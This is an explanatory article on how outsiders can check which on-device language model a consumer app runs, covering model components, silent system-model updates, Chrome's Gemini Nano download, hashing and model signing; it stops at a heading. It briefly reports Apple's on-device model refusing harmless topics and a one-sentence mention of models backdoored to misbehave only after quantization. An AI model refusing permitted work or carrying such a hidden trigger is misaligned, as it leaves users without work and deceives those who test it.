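# Checking which AI model a consumer app runs on the device

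## What does it mean to say that an app runs a particular model?

An on-device language model does its computing on the user's own phone or laptop, sometimes inside a browser, whereas most chatbots do theirs on a company's servers. Like any language model, it generates text piece by piece, and its output depends mainly on its weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses to compute. Weights are also called parameters, and a model's size is given in billions of them. On-device models are now ordinary consumer software. *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026) reports that over 140 million devices have Gemini Nano, the model Google supplies with Android. In June 2026 Apple announced two models for its own devices, the 3-billion-parameter AFM 3 Core and the 20-billion-parameter AFM 3 Core Advanced.

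Apps that process text on the device can advertise that private text stays there and that they work without a connection. They may also tell users which model they run. Whether anyone can check that statement depends first on what it means, and "this app runs model X" is less definite than it seems.

### The parts behind the name

The "model" that a user sees in an app is at least seven things working together. Someone, usually the app's developer or the maker of the operating system, can change any of them without changing the name on the screen, and the answers may change too.

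- The weights are what people usually mean when they name a model. They come as one or more large files.
- A tokenizer cuts the user's text into numbered pieces, called tokens, and turns the output back into text. Weights trained with one tokenizer produce nonsense with another, so the two normally travel together.
- An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour while leaving the base file untouched. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, put the adapter that Apple loads with Core Advanced at 28.7 MiB, beside a main file of 4.95 GB. Further training for one task can matter a good deal. When Google gave Gemini Nano extra training for particular features, its score on Google's own summarization benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.1, according to the Android Developers Blog (2025). A model made in this way is a fine-tune, whether the developer ships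 the changes as an adapter or writes them into the base weights.
- Quantization means storing the weights at lower precision so that they fit. At 16 bits each, 20 billion weights would fill 40 GB; Apple's 4.95 GB works out at about two bits each. Quantization changes the file and, slightly, the behaviour. One named model can therefore exist as several files. Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) gives 4.2 GB for Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, while Stegmüller, in *Lokales KI-Modell*, gives 3.11 GB for the package that Google prepared for the Pixel 10's chip.
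- The runtime is the software that carries out the arithmetic. Phones differ so much that the common runtimes generate part of their code on the device itself, as an engineer in the field explains in *Mobile AI is different* (2026). Engineers also swap operations for mathematically equivalent ones that suit a given chip. Equivalent on paper still leaves room for different rounding, which can tip the choice between two nearly equal words. Some go further and prune the model, which changes the weights themselves.
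- A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's text. Users rarely see it, and a developer can rewrite it in a minute.
- Safety filters screen what goes in and what comes out. On Apple's system Simon found two separate safety models of 300 million parameters each, with a tokenizer of their own, which Apple can update without touching the main model.

Filters are easy to overlook because they act only occasionally. In a thread listed under *Foundation Models* on Apple's forum, a developer reported that the system refused to tag harmless text that mentioned grief or death, although it would summarize the same text. A filter probably caused this, though the model itself may have learned to refuse during training. The distinction hardly matters to someone with a journaling app, because entries about a funeral go untagged either way and the model's name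 doesn't explain why.

### One name, several sets of weights

Even the weights can vary under a single name. App developers use Apple's on-device model under the name "SystemLanguageModel", and Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* page lists three versions, each for a different range of operating-system releases from 26.0 to 27.0. Since version 27, the model also depends on the hardware. The iPhone 17 Pro has Core Advanced, which keeps its 20 billion parameters in flash storage and activates between 1 and 4 billion at a time, while the iPhone 16 has the 3-billion-parameter Core.

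One developer discovered this by accident. *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly* describes how the developer ran the same 50 test cases through the same build of an app on both kinds of phone, under the same iOS 27 beta. The iPhone 17 Pro Max completed 49 cases and the iPhone 16 completed 30. The model on the iPhone 16 called the app's functions 222 times, compared with 67 on the newer phone, and some runs exceeded the amount of text it can handle at once. This was one person's test on unfinished software, so the gap may be larger or smaller in other apps. It arose because the two phones run different models, as an Apple employee confirmed in reply.

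Google uses the name Gemini Nano even more loosely, for different generations of model on different Android phones. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists "nano-v2" for the Pixel 9 and "nano-v3" for the Pixel 10. Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, counted seven phones with the newest generation, Gemini Nano 4, which comes in Fast and Full versions. Android Authority tested three models on a single phone by asking them to solve 3x + 27 = 48. Preview versions of Gemini Nano 4 Fast and Full both produced the correct answer, 7, while Gemini Nano 3 produced 8.

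In the Chrome browser, "Gemini Nano" may mean a variant with about 4 billion parameters or one with about 2 billion. Chrome picks one after a quick test of the computer's graphics processor, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025). A web page that uses the model can't find out the version programmatically, but a user can look it up on an internal page of the browser. Android and iOS let an app query the operating system for which model it has, but the app need not pass this information on to the user.

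### How the model reaches the device

A developer can pack the weights inside the app, so that they arrive with the installation and change only with an app update. The obstacle is that the weights would make a simple app, such as one for taking notes, much larger. In the talk *Gemini Nano on device*, Google employees Muntenescu and Gaymond (2026) put the smallest useful models at roughly 1 GB and the ones that Google ships at 3 to 4 GB in total.

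To keep the initial download small, an app may leave out the model's weights and fetch them on first use from the developer's server or a public collection of models. Unless the app accepts only one exact file, the developer can then put a different model on the server without releasing a new version of the app.

An app can also use a system model, which the operating system or browser supplies and many apps share. On Android, a service called AICore distributes and updates Gemini Nano for all the apps that use it. The platform's maker decides which model runs. An Apple employee wrote in *Use different model in foundation model* that an app cannot specify which on-device model it gets, because the type of device and the version of the operating system determine it. An app also cannot keep an older version when Apple replaces it.

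Developers also have less room to fine-tune system models than they did. Under version 26 of Apple's systems, they could train an adapter for the system model, but they had to train a new one for each version of the base model. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, an Apple employee replied to a request for version 27 tools that the company no longer supports adapters. A developer who wants to run a fine-tune on an iPhone now has to supply a whole model.

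Many apps mix these routes with a server. Google offers Android developers a "hybrid" mode that uses Gemini Nano on phones that have it and a cloud model on others. At its 2026 developer conference, Apple opened its framework in a similar way, so the same programming interface can use the system model, Apple's own servers, a local model that the app brings or another company's server model. The Next Web's *Apple's real AI story isn't Siri* notes that developers can swap one for another without rewriting their code. The switch may be invisible to the user. When someone at the Google talk asked whether the assistant on his phone answered a weather question locally or from a server, Muntenescu could say only that she expected a server.

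### An invented app

Larkpad is a hypothetical note-taking app. According to its app store page, it runs a particular open model with 4 billion parameters on the user's phone, fine-tuned by the developer to summarize notes. An open model is one whose publisher has put the weights online for anyone to download. The file would take up 8 GB at 16 bits per weight, so Larkpad's developer has quantized it to 4 bits, which reduces it to about 2 GB. The app downloads this file after installation.

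That sentence in the store makes three claims: the base model is the one named, the developer has fine-tuned it for notes, and the computing happens on the phone. Any one of these could be false while the other two are true.

### Four checks

Checking Larkpad's statement comes down to four questions.

1. Is the file the published one?
2. Did the app load that file?
3. Did that file produce this answer?
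4. Did the developer make and test the model as stated?

Comparing a file with a published one is the most familiar of these tasks. A hash is a short value computed from a file. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, so two people can check that they have the same file by comparing hashes, without exchanging the file itself. A signature is a value made with a private key. It shows who vouched for a file or statement and that the file or statement has not changed since. Some publishers also enter their releases in a transparency log, a public list that they can add entries to but that nobody can remove entries from unnoticed.

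The base model's publisher may well post a hash, but Larkpad's file will not match it, because fine-tuning and quantization both changed the bits. A mismatch therefore doesn't distinguish an honest developer from a dishonest one. Only Larkpad's developer can publish the hash the file should have, unless the app ships the fine-tune as a separate adapter and leaves the base file exactly as its publisher released it.

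Even if the hash matches, the app may be running a different model while the right file sits unused on the phone. This often happens for harmless reasons. For example, Chrome keeps running its current model while it downloads a new one, then switches once the download finishes. To learn what a machine has loaded, a distant party needs evidence from the machine itself. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor or virtual machine isolated from the rest of the system, including its operating system, so that other software cannot easily interfere with what runs there. Remote attestation is a protocol in which hardware signs a measurement of the software on a machine so that a distant party, called the verifier, can check this evidence and decide whether to accept it. Depending on the system, the measurement may cover the file of weights or only the program that reads it.

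An app can load the right model file and still show an answer that came from somewhere else. Larkpad might load its model at startup but send long notes to a server, or a safety filter might replace the model's output with a stock refusal. The adapter and the system prompt also affect the answer, and a hash of the base weights covers neither.

The last question is about provenance, the record of where a model came from and what its makers did to it. Developers usually state this in a model card, a document that describes what the model is, how it was made and how it performed in tests. Larkpad's file could match its published hash, load correctly and write every summary, even if the developer had trained it on different data from what the card lists. A more ordinary problem is that the test scores belong to the 16-bit model and nobody repeated the tests on the 4-bit file that users have.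 Nobody could tell this from the file. Even a careful model card gives no evidence about which file is on a user's phone.

A Larkpad user will mostly want to know whether their notes stay on the phone, which depends on where each answer comes from. They might then ask whether the model is the same as last month's, and whether the base model's good reputation still applies after the fine-tune.

The company that runs the app store wants to know whether the weights that Larkpad downloads after review are the ones its reviewers saw, and whether new weights could make the app do things that its listing does not mention. It is in the best position to check, since it usually also controls the operating system. If an app uses the system model, though, the company would be checking its own product.

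A regulator would ask whether the statement in the store is true for everyone who installed Larkpad, whether their phones are cheap or expensive. It would also ask who is responsible for the fine-tune and whether the published tests apply to the file that people received. If someone complains in June about a summary that Larkpad wrote in March, the developer may have replaced the model twice since then, and the regulator will need evidence that somebody saved in March.

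## What is known about apps running a different model from the one claimed?

Nobody seems to have published a case of a consumer app advertising one on-device model and deliberately running another. Almost all the published evidence of substitution comes from servers. Researchers have tested companies that sell access to a named open model and found some whose answers did not match that model. The documented cases on phones, laptops and browsers are milder. They involve system models that change with an update, labels that cover several models, a base model that its maker does not name, and a browser that downloads a model without the user's permission.

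### Updates that replace a system model

In June 2026 a developer asked Apple whether an app could be "pinned" to one version of the on-device model and keep it through operating system updates. An Apple engineer replied in the Apple Developer Forums thread *For Model Control & Metadata* that this is not currently possible. The engineer recommended using Apple's Evaluations framework to rerun test prompts after each update and look for answers that got worse. In another thread, *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, Apple repeated that apps cannot pin a version and added that they cannot retrieve the model's version.

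That second restriction has since eased. In *Use different model in foundation model*, Apple at first suggested a workaround of checking how much text the model can handle, because a limit of about 4,000 tokens meant it was the smaller Core model. *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly* records that by the sixth beta of iOS 27, an Apple employee was pointing developers to a "variant" property that identifies the model.

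In the February 2026 entry of its *Foundation Models updates*, Apple warned developers that the model would change when a person installed version 26.4, and advised them to test their prompts again. Apple released 26.4 to the public on 24 March, according to the Japanese technology site applech2 (2026).

At least one app worked much worse after the change. The developer of Spatial Agents, which builds topic dashboards from web articles, wrote in Apple Developer Forums' *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics* that the app had run well on 26.3. On 26.4 the model refused almost every topic, even "MIT Innovation", and the developer called the published app "useless". Apple had promised in its release notes that 26.4 would block harmless content less often. It apologized, asked for an example that failed, and suggested starting the instructions by giving the model a clear role, such as newsroom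 expert. Another developer with the same problem had started sending the affected tasks to a custom model instead. For those tasks, users of the second app went from Apple's old model to its new one and then to a third, and they may have had no sign of either switch.

The developer of a health app that summarizes users' glucose and menstrual-cycle data made a more controlled comparison. The developer reported in *Foundation Models* that the app had worked on iOS 26, but that every prompt failed on the second beta of iOS 27 with the same phone, code and prompts. Loosening Apple's safety filter did not help, so the developer blamed the model. Apple may have fixed the problem before the final release.

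An app's test results apply to a model that disappears from each phone when its owner updates it. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to record the old model's outputs while they can, because they can get the older model only as part of the beta program. It also suggests keeping a separate prompt for each model version, and the app may fetch these prompts from a server.

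Developers also have more models to test. An Apple employee explained in Apple Developer Forums' *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware* that, until iOS 27, all supported devices on the same system version had the same model. A developer who supports every release from 26.0 to 27.0 now has four to test, two from each generation. Users update at different times, so one release of an app can run on all four at once.

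Google doesn't give web developers any more control. Ellis (2025), in *Chrome Built-in-AI version control*, asked whether a web page could keep an older version of the browser's model. Thomas Steiner, who works in developer relations at Google, replied that it could not. He added that users won't know when an update has happened, and that Google deliberately hides the version from web pages. According to Google, Chrome checks for a new model each time it starts and for new adapters every day. A website's proofreading feature could therefore behave differently from one day to the next even if nobody had changed the site.

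Specialists also have trouble keeping track of which model an app uses. Apple's Shortcuts app has a feature that lets users call a model. When MacStories wrote about the feature, Apple had not said which versions it used, so the reviewer could only assume they were the latest.

### Labels that cover several models

The best-documented naming case involves Ollama, a popular program for downloading open models and running them on one's own computer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters whose files, at roughly 650 GB, are far too large for a laptop. DeepSeek also released six much smaller models made by distillation, which in this case meant training existing Qwen and Llama models on text generated by R1. DeepSeek included the original model family in each name, as in "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B". Ollama instead listed the small models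 as different sizes of "deepseek-r1", so anyone who requested "deepseek-r1:14b" received a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Willison (2025) called Ollama's naming confusing in *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*.

A few months later, Ollama put DeepSeek's updated R1 and a new small model under the existing name. Willison reports in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528* that the same label, "deepseek-r1:8b", then fetched a model built on Qwen 3 instead of one built on Llama. He recommended a longer label that specifies the base model and the quantization. He then had to correct himself because the short label pointed to a 5.2 GB, 4-bit file, and he had downloaded an 8.9 GB, 8-bit file.

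Ollama's listing prints the full name, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, just above the short command. *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama*, a hostile essay by Sleeping Robots, accuses the project of misleading users about what they are running. Because the listing shows the full name, it is easier to call the labelling confusing than deceptive, at least for people who read the listing. But someone using an app built on the model might see only "DeepSeek R1". And if the app fetches its model by the short label, two people who installed it a week apart could have models built on different base models.

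Nobody outside Apple and Google can say exactly which models Apple's current ones descend from. In June 2026 Apple described them as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" but did not name a Google model. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes them as distilled from unspecified Gemini models. Apple announced the collaboration itself, so this is incomplete disclosure rather than a secret that outsiders exposed. The models' origin would be hard to establish by examining their files, because distillation passes on behaviour without necessarily copying any weights, so the smaller model's file need not resemble the larger one's.

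### Chrome's 4 GB download

On 4 May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* on That Privacy Guy. He had created a new Chrome profile on 23 April for an automated program to visit 100 websites, and no person had typed or clicked anything in it. A few days later he found 4 GB of Gemini Nano weights there. According to macOS's own log of file changes, which Chrome cannot edit, Chrome had created a folder, unpacked the model and moved it into place on 24 April in under 15 minutes. Hanff also cited reports from Windows users that Chrome downloads the file again after they delete it. He considers the practice a breach of European privacy law.

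In Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, the reporter found the file in the same place and agreed that Chrome never asks for consent.

Google did not dispute the download. In a statement to 9to5Google (*Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI*, 2026), the company said Chrome had offered Gemini Nano since 2024, for scam detection and for developers to use, "without sending your data to the cloud". It said Chrome removes the model when a computer runs short of resources, and that in February it had started rolling out a setting to turn the model off. 9to5Google found the setting on a Windows computer but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome.

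By August, Google's help page had become more specific, listing about 20 GB of free space, an unmetered connection and a sufficiently fast device as requirements for Chrome to download the models (Kerns, 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*). The installed files still take up about 4 GB.

Google also tells developers that the download usually starts when a web page first calls one of the browser's AI functions. If the browser profile is new and scam detection is on, it sometimes starts when a page only checks whether a function is available. This might explain why Hanff's day-old profile downloaded the model as it went from site to site, although nobody had requested it. Hanff attributes the download to a background-download feature that he found switched on.

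To turn it off, a user opens Chrome's settings, selects System and switches off "On-device AI". Kerns reports that this removes the models and stops Chrome from downloading them again, whereas deleting the files by hand does not prevent another download. Features that depend on the local model then stop working. Other AI features still work because they never relied on it, according to a Google support page quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*.

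Hanff points out that the most prominent AI feature in Chrome 147, a button marked "AI Mode" in the address bar, sends what people type to Google's servers and does not use the local model. People who have just learned that there is a language model on their disk could easily assume that AI Mode uses it. This detail bears more directly on which model is running than the download does, since nobody has suggested that the downloaded file was anything other than Gemini Nano.

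Google used to state in the setting that the on-device models ran "without sending your data to Google servers". In a later post on That Privacy Guy, Hanff showed that Google had removed those words. He offered three possible explanations: the claim was false, the design was changing, or Google's lawyers had become cautious. The edit alone doesn't show which is right, or whether any data left a device.

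### Who would gain from a substitution?

A company that runs a model on its servers pays for every answer, so it can save money by quietly switching to a smaller or more heavily quantized model. On a device, the user supplies the processor and the battery, so that saving mostly disappears.

Developers would still have some reasons to substitute a smaller model. A smaller file costs less to deliver. Sending the 2 GB model of Larkpad, the invented note-taking app, to a million phones means transferring 2 million GB, and a model half the size would halve that. The smaller model would also run faster and work on cheaper phones, which probably matters more to a small developer than the bandwidth. A developer who advertised the larger model but shipped the smaller one would get these advantages while still benefiting from the larger model's reputation.

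A developer might also want to hide where a model came from because its licence imposes conditions or customers distrust the company that made it. Licence terms can be unclear even when a model's origin is public. When DeepSeek released its Llama-based models under the permissive MIT licence, Willison wasn't sure that Llama's terms allowed it.

The substitution with the most serious consequences for privacy is using a model on a server instead of one on the device. Running the server costs the developer money, but it gives better answers on weak phones and lets the developer see users' text. An app marketed as private would have a lot to lose if someone noticed.

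Apple and Google have less need to substitute a different model, because the names "SystemLanguageModel" and "Gemini Nano" are so loosely tied to particular weights that either company can replace the model and truthfully keep the name. An outsider who tampered with a model file would have a different motive, to influence the answers, and the app's developer might know no more about the tampering than its users do.

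### Would anyone have noticed?

The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because people mostly aren't in a good position to find them. Gemini Nano had been in Chrome for about two years before the dispute in May 2026, although Hanff notes that users had been mentioning the file in forums for over a year. Users had a clue in that case because the file took up 4 GB of disk space. Replacing one 2 GB model with another of the same size would leave no such clue.

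The Apple cases were discovered because apps stopped working or a developer happened to run the same 50 tests on two phones. People noticed Ollama's relabelling because the listing is public and some users, such as Willison, read model names closely. If a developer advertised a 4-billion-parameter model in Larkpad but shipped one with 3 billion, they would probably get only a few complaints about dull summaries.

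A lack of reports that an app runs a different model from the one it claims is slightly more reassuring for some products than for others. If a desktop program stores its model as an ordinary file, users can inspect it and might notice a crude substitution under a well-known name. Most people can't inspect a phone app's files this way.

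## What do a hash and a signature prove about a model file?

Hashes and signatures work as well for a 2 GB model as for a photograph. They can show whether the file is the published one, which is the first of the four checks. This requires a published copy of the right file to compare it with, and for on-device models there often isn't one.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

SHA-256, the most common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different value, so the hashes don't show how much two files differ. Different files can in principle share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody has published two files that share a SHA-256 hash. In practice, a match is as good as comparing the files bit by bit. A mismatch is much less informative, because it could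 mean that someone replaced the model or only corrected a typo in a description stored in the file.

For a large file or a collection of files, engineers often build a Merkle tree. They hash each piece, then hash groups of those hashes together, and repeat until one value, the root, remains. Suppose Larkpad's developer splits the app's 2 GB model into four 500 MB blocks. The hashes in this example are made up and shortened to four characters.

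1. The developer hashes each block. Block A gives 3f1c, B gives 90ab, C gives 7d42 and D gives c815.
2. Joining the hashes of A and B and hashing the result gives e26b. Doing the same for C and D gives 51f0.
3. Joining e26b and 51f0 and hashing the result gives the root, a97d.

If anyone alters block C, its hash changes, which changes 51f0 and the root. The developer can therefore publish only the root, a97d, to cover all four blocks. Someone who has only block C can check it without the other 1.5 GB, because C, c815 and e26b are enough to recompute the root.

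Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, consider a model with 7 billion parameters, cut into about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. Checking one block takes about 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, and doubling the number of blocks adds only one hash. But checking a random sample of blocks is a poor way to check the whole file. If someone had altered 100 blocks, a checker would need to examine roughly 800,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the file is already on the phone, hashing all of it is simpler.

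If a published hash sits on the same server as the model file, anyone who can replace the file can replace the hash too. A signature solves this problem, because creating a valid one for the replacement file requires the publisher's private key.

### How a publisher signs a model

The main signing format designed for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. It treats a model as a collection of files, such as weights, a tokenizer and settings. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes roughly the following process.

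1. The signing tool hashes every file. It can cut very large files into pieces and hash them in parallel.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so one signature covers every file.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a separate file, and leaves the model's own files alone.
5. A person who downloads the model runs the tool again. It checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the list.

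Signing the list, instead of each file separately, stops people from combining signed weights with a signed tokenizer from a different release. In a demonstration in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the user signs a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model and checks it successfully. After the user deletes one settings file, the check fails, although the weights are the same.

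*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests also computing a root hash for the manifest. This gives the whole model one short identifier that other documents can use to refer to it.

People also have to trust the program that does the checking. Sigstore's *Releases* lists a bug in the first stable version of the command-line tool. When a signature failed the check, the tool also reported that the signature had passed. Version 1.0.1 fixed this.

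### A long-lived key or a public log

To check a signature, a user has to know whose it should be. NVIDIA takes the traditional approach of signing with its own private key and publishing a certificate that contains the matching public key. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download this certificate and use it to check the signatures on the company's models. If a long-lived key like this leaks, a thief could sign other models in the company's name, possibly without leaving any public trace.

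Sigstore, a set of free signing tools and services, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the signature to that account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log, and the signer keeps a proof that the entry exists. The log is also a Merkle tree, so this proof is a short series of hashes like the one for block C. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that anyone can use the proof to check the model long after the certificate expires.

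Watching the log also helps a company catch an employee who signs a model in its name without permission, though it doesn't prevent the signing. Someone who took over the right account could also produce a valid signature, but the log entry would be public.

With Sigstore, users still need to know which account to expect, because a signature from another account can also be valid. In OpenSSF's podcast interview *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, said that several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face publish Llama models. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, and others belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name is not enough.

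When Google announced the first stable version of the signing tool, it wrote that because of the public log "any user would get the exact same model". This claim seems too strong. A developer could sign two models from the same account and send them to different users, and both would pass the check. The log would contain two entries, which might make someone suspicious, but an ordinary update also adds a new entry.

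### Who signs models today?

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and gives them a "Signed" badge. Maruseac said that Kaggle, another model-sharing site, has been adding signatures when people upload models and checking them on its own systems. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that IBM and Cohere have also adopted the format. Hugging Face is a major exception, as ralphbean's proposal *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* noted that the site had no feature for signing the models it receives, though the project hoped to change that.

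Checking lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes checks at download as still manual even on servers, where engineers have more control than on phones, although Red Hat supplies an add-on that automates them. Maruseac hopes that common machine-learning software such as PyTorch will eventually block a model from loading if its signature fails. He also said Ollama would benefit from signature checks.

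Sigstore released its tool *model-signing 1.1.1* in October 2025, and Maruseac said in July 2026 that version 1.2 would follow soon. The specification was at version 1.0 in January 2026, according to OpenSSF's *Advancing Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Signing Larkpad's model

Larkpad's developer could sign the 2 GB file together with its tokenizer and settings, and build the expected signer's identity into the app. The app would then check each download and refuse a model that anyone else had signed. This would protect users if an intruder took over the download server or the company hosting the files altered them.

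A signature check would do much less to protect users from the developer. If the developer advertises a model with 4 billion parameters on the store page but signs one with 3 billion, the check passes. The developer also wrote the app that does the checking. To repeat the check, an outsider would need a copy of the file from the phone, which most users can't get.

The signature would still be useful to a regulator. If somebody had saved the March version of the model, its signature would make it hard for the developer to deny in June that it had released that version. A log entry would show when the developer signed it. Neither the signature nor the log entry would prove that a particular phone had used that version.

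CoSAI recommends checking a model after download and again just before loading it into memory, because someone could change the file in between. OpenSSF also recommends a check each time the model is used. To do this, Larkpad would have to read 2 GB from storage at every launch, and the result would still show only that the right file was on the phone at the time of the check, not that the app then used it.

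### What changes a model's hash?

Any quantized copy, like Larkpad's file, has a different hash from the original. So does a merged fine-tune, in which the developer has added an adapter's changes to the base weights and saved the result. Preparing a model for a particular chip can also change the hash, because it can rearrange the weights or quantize them again. For example, Google's Pixel 10 package of Gemma 4 E2B is smaller than the general version, so their hashes differ.

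Converting a model to another file format can change the hash without changing any weights. Liu and Tsai converted a small Qwen model to GGUF, a format that many programs for running models locally can read. When they used the converter version the publisher had named, their file matched the published one exactly. A newer version produced the same weights but different metadata, which changed the hash. A quantization program caused a similar problem by writing a file path from the user's computer into its output.

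Liu and Tsai avoided the metadata by hashing each tensor, or array of weights, separately. Even then, numerically identical models sometimes produced different hashes. In two files, one tensor contained blocks of all zeros, which computers with Arm and Intel-type processors stored as different bytes.

### What changes the behaviour but not the hash?

An adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the base model's file, so that file's hash and signature remain valid. Suppose the base model's publisher had released and signed its own 4-bit file, and Larkpad shipped it untouched with the fine-tune as a separate adapter. Anyone with access to the files could confirm that the base was genuine, but the adapter could still make the model summarize notes better, refuse certain subjects or favour particular products.

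By default, the OMS tool would detect an adapter added to the signed folder, because the manifest doesn't list it. Since version 1.1.0, users have been able to set the tool to ignore unlisted files. This is convenient for someone who keeps notes beside a model, but it also lets an unsigned adapter go undetected. Larkpad's developer could avoid the problem by signing a second manifest that lists both the base file and the adapter.

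Even that manifest would not cover a system prompt that is in the app's code or fetched from a server. A hash of the weights alone also does not cover the chat template, which arranges the user's words and the developer's instructions into the form the model expects. GGUF files usually contain the template, so a hash of the whole file covers it. Liu and Tsai cite two 2026 papers in which a malicious template changed a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

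### Intact files that work badly

CoSAI's guide says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Google, in its case for signing, assumes that nobody has compromised the computers used to train the model. If somebody had, the developer would put a valid signature on a bad model.

Quantization provides the clearest evidence that an intact file can contain a model that performs poorly. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 quantized builds from Ollama's official library on programming problems. Seven of them each solved at most 6 of 164 problems, and all seven were low-precision versions of models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. To check whether files had been damaged, Patodiya rebuilt five suspect builds from the original weights. All five matched the library's copies tensor for tensor, so Ollama was distributing exactly what the conversion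 had produced, and the models failed because of the conversion.

The cause was at least partly a missing calibration step, in which the quantizer measures which weights matter most and preserves them more carefully. With calibration, one 3-billion-parameter model went from solving no problems to solving between 76 and 113, depending on the precision. But a smaller model from the same family had worked without calibration, so the quantization recipe alone did not show which builds would fail, and finding out required running them.

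Some of the damage is harder to notice. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small models quantized below 4 bits often still write fluently, and even use rare words, after losing the ability to define them. With a common 4-bit method, every build with at least 1 billion parameters was stable except one, which lost 5%. Larkpad's 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits falls in the safer range, but defining words is a different task from summarizing notes, so the developer would still need to test the 4-bit file on notes.

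Researchers have also shown that someone can prepare a full-precision model that behaves normally until another person quantizes it. In that case the original's signature is valid, the person who quantizes it does nothing wrong, and tests on the original don't reveal the problem.

### Can each conversion be recorded and signed?

A mismatch with the base model may matter less if everyone who changes a model signs a record of the change. CoSAI recommends a new signature after every fine-tune or quantization, with links back to the earlier models. Larkpad's file would then come with a signed statement that the developer had fine-tuned a particular base model, and another that the 4-bit file came from that fine-tune. Sharif has proposed a longer chain, from training data to individual answers, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. The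 draft is an individual proposal, not a standard.

The OMS format doesn't yet do this well. Each statement needs its own file, and Maruseac said a model with a long history could end up with tens of them. Version 2 is meant to combine them, including statements such as "model B is a quantization of model A". In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues for keeping the model's own signature independent of these statements, so that adding a test report later doesn't invalidate it. But someone could then remove an unwelcome statement and the model's signature would still pass, so a careful recipient would need to decide in advance which statements to require.

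Such records would make honest mistakes easier to trace and give a regulator a specific false statement to cite. But Larkpad's developer would sign every link after the base model, and could sign a false one. Liu and Tsai make this objection about quantized models generally, since the person who quantizes an open model is often not the one who released it.

Liu and Tsai propose that other people repeat the conversion and check whether they get the same file. Programmers already do this with ordinary software, and more than 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system come out identical when rebuilt. To see whether this could work for models, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization. For 148 of them, the original weights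 and any calibration data appeared to be available, and the main thing missing was a record of the software and settings used.

These details matter because of rounding. To quantize a block of weights, the program searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy, which involves many sums of the form a × b + c. Some processors round only at the end, and others also round after the multiplication. When two scales are almost equally good, this difference can change which one the program picks, and so change the stored weights. With default settings, an Arm computer and an Intel-type computer produced different files for three of the four quantization types that Liu and Tsai tried. Changing one setting made the files match for all four types, with no measurable loss of quality. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the popular program they tested, had not made that setting the default.

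Their rebuilding trial gives some reason for optimism. They chose four Qwen collections whose publisher discloses more than most and tried to rebuild eight files. Using only the information on the model cards, they could rebuild one. After adding the right build setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they could rebuild seven on an Intel-type computer. They couldn't rebuild the eighth, which came from an older version of the software, because they couldn't work out what kind of computer the publisher had used.

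Calibration was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai repeated it for one model with the same text and software version, and none of the 186 sets of measurements matched exactly. The differences were typically about 0.005%, but they changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized file. A publisher who wants others to be able to check the conversion therefore has to release the measurements, not just the text.

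Under this proposal, the person who quantizes a model signs a list of all these inputs, and independent rebuilders post their results in a transparency log, where users could look them up without rebuilding anything. This could work well for popular open models, because one rebuild serves everyone who downloads the file.

It fits Larkpad less well because rebuilding the 4-bit file would require the 8 GB fine-tune it came from, which may be the developer's most valuable asset. The developer could show the fine-tune to an auditor in confidence, and users would then rely on the auditor's signature. But this would check only the quantization. To confirm that the fine-tune came from the named base model, the auditor would need further evidence, such as the original adapter. The auditor could merge the adapter into the base weights and compare the result with the 8 GB file.

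## What do operating systems and app stores check and publish?

Few people will hash a model file on their own phone. Apple, Google and Microsoft can do it more easily because they write the operating systems, deliver the updates and run the main app stores. Google now publishes hashes of its own Android apps so that outsiders can check them. None of the three appears to publish hashes of the language models it supplies with its devices, and the app stores mostly leave developers to describe their own models.

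### How a log shows that nothing was removed

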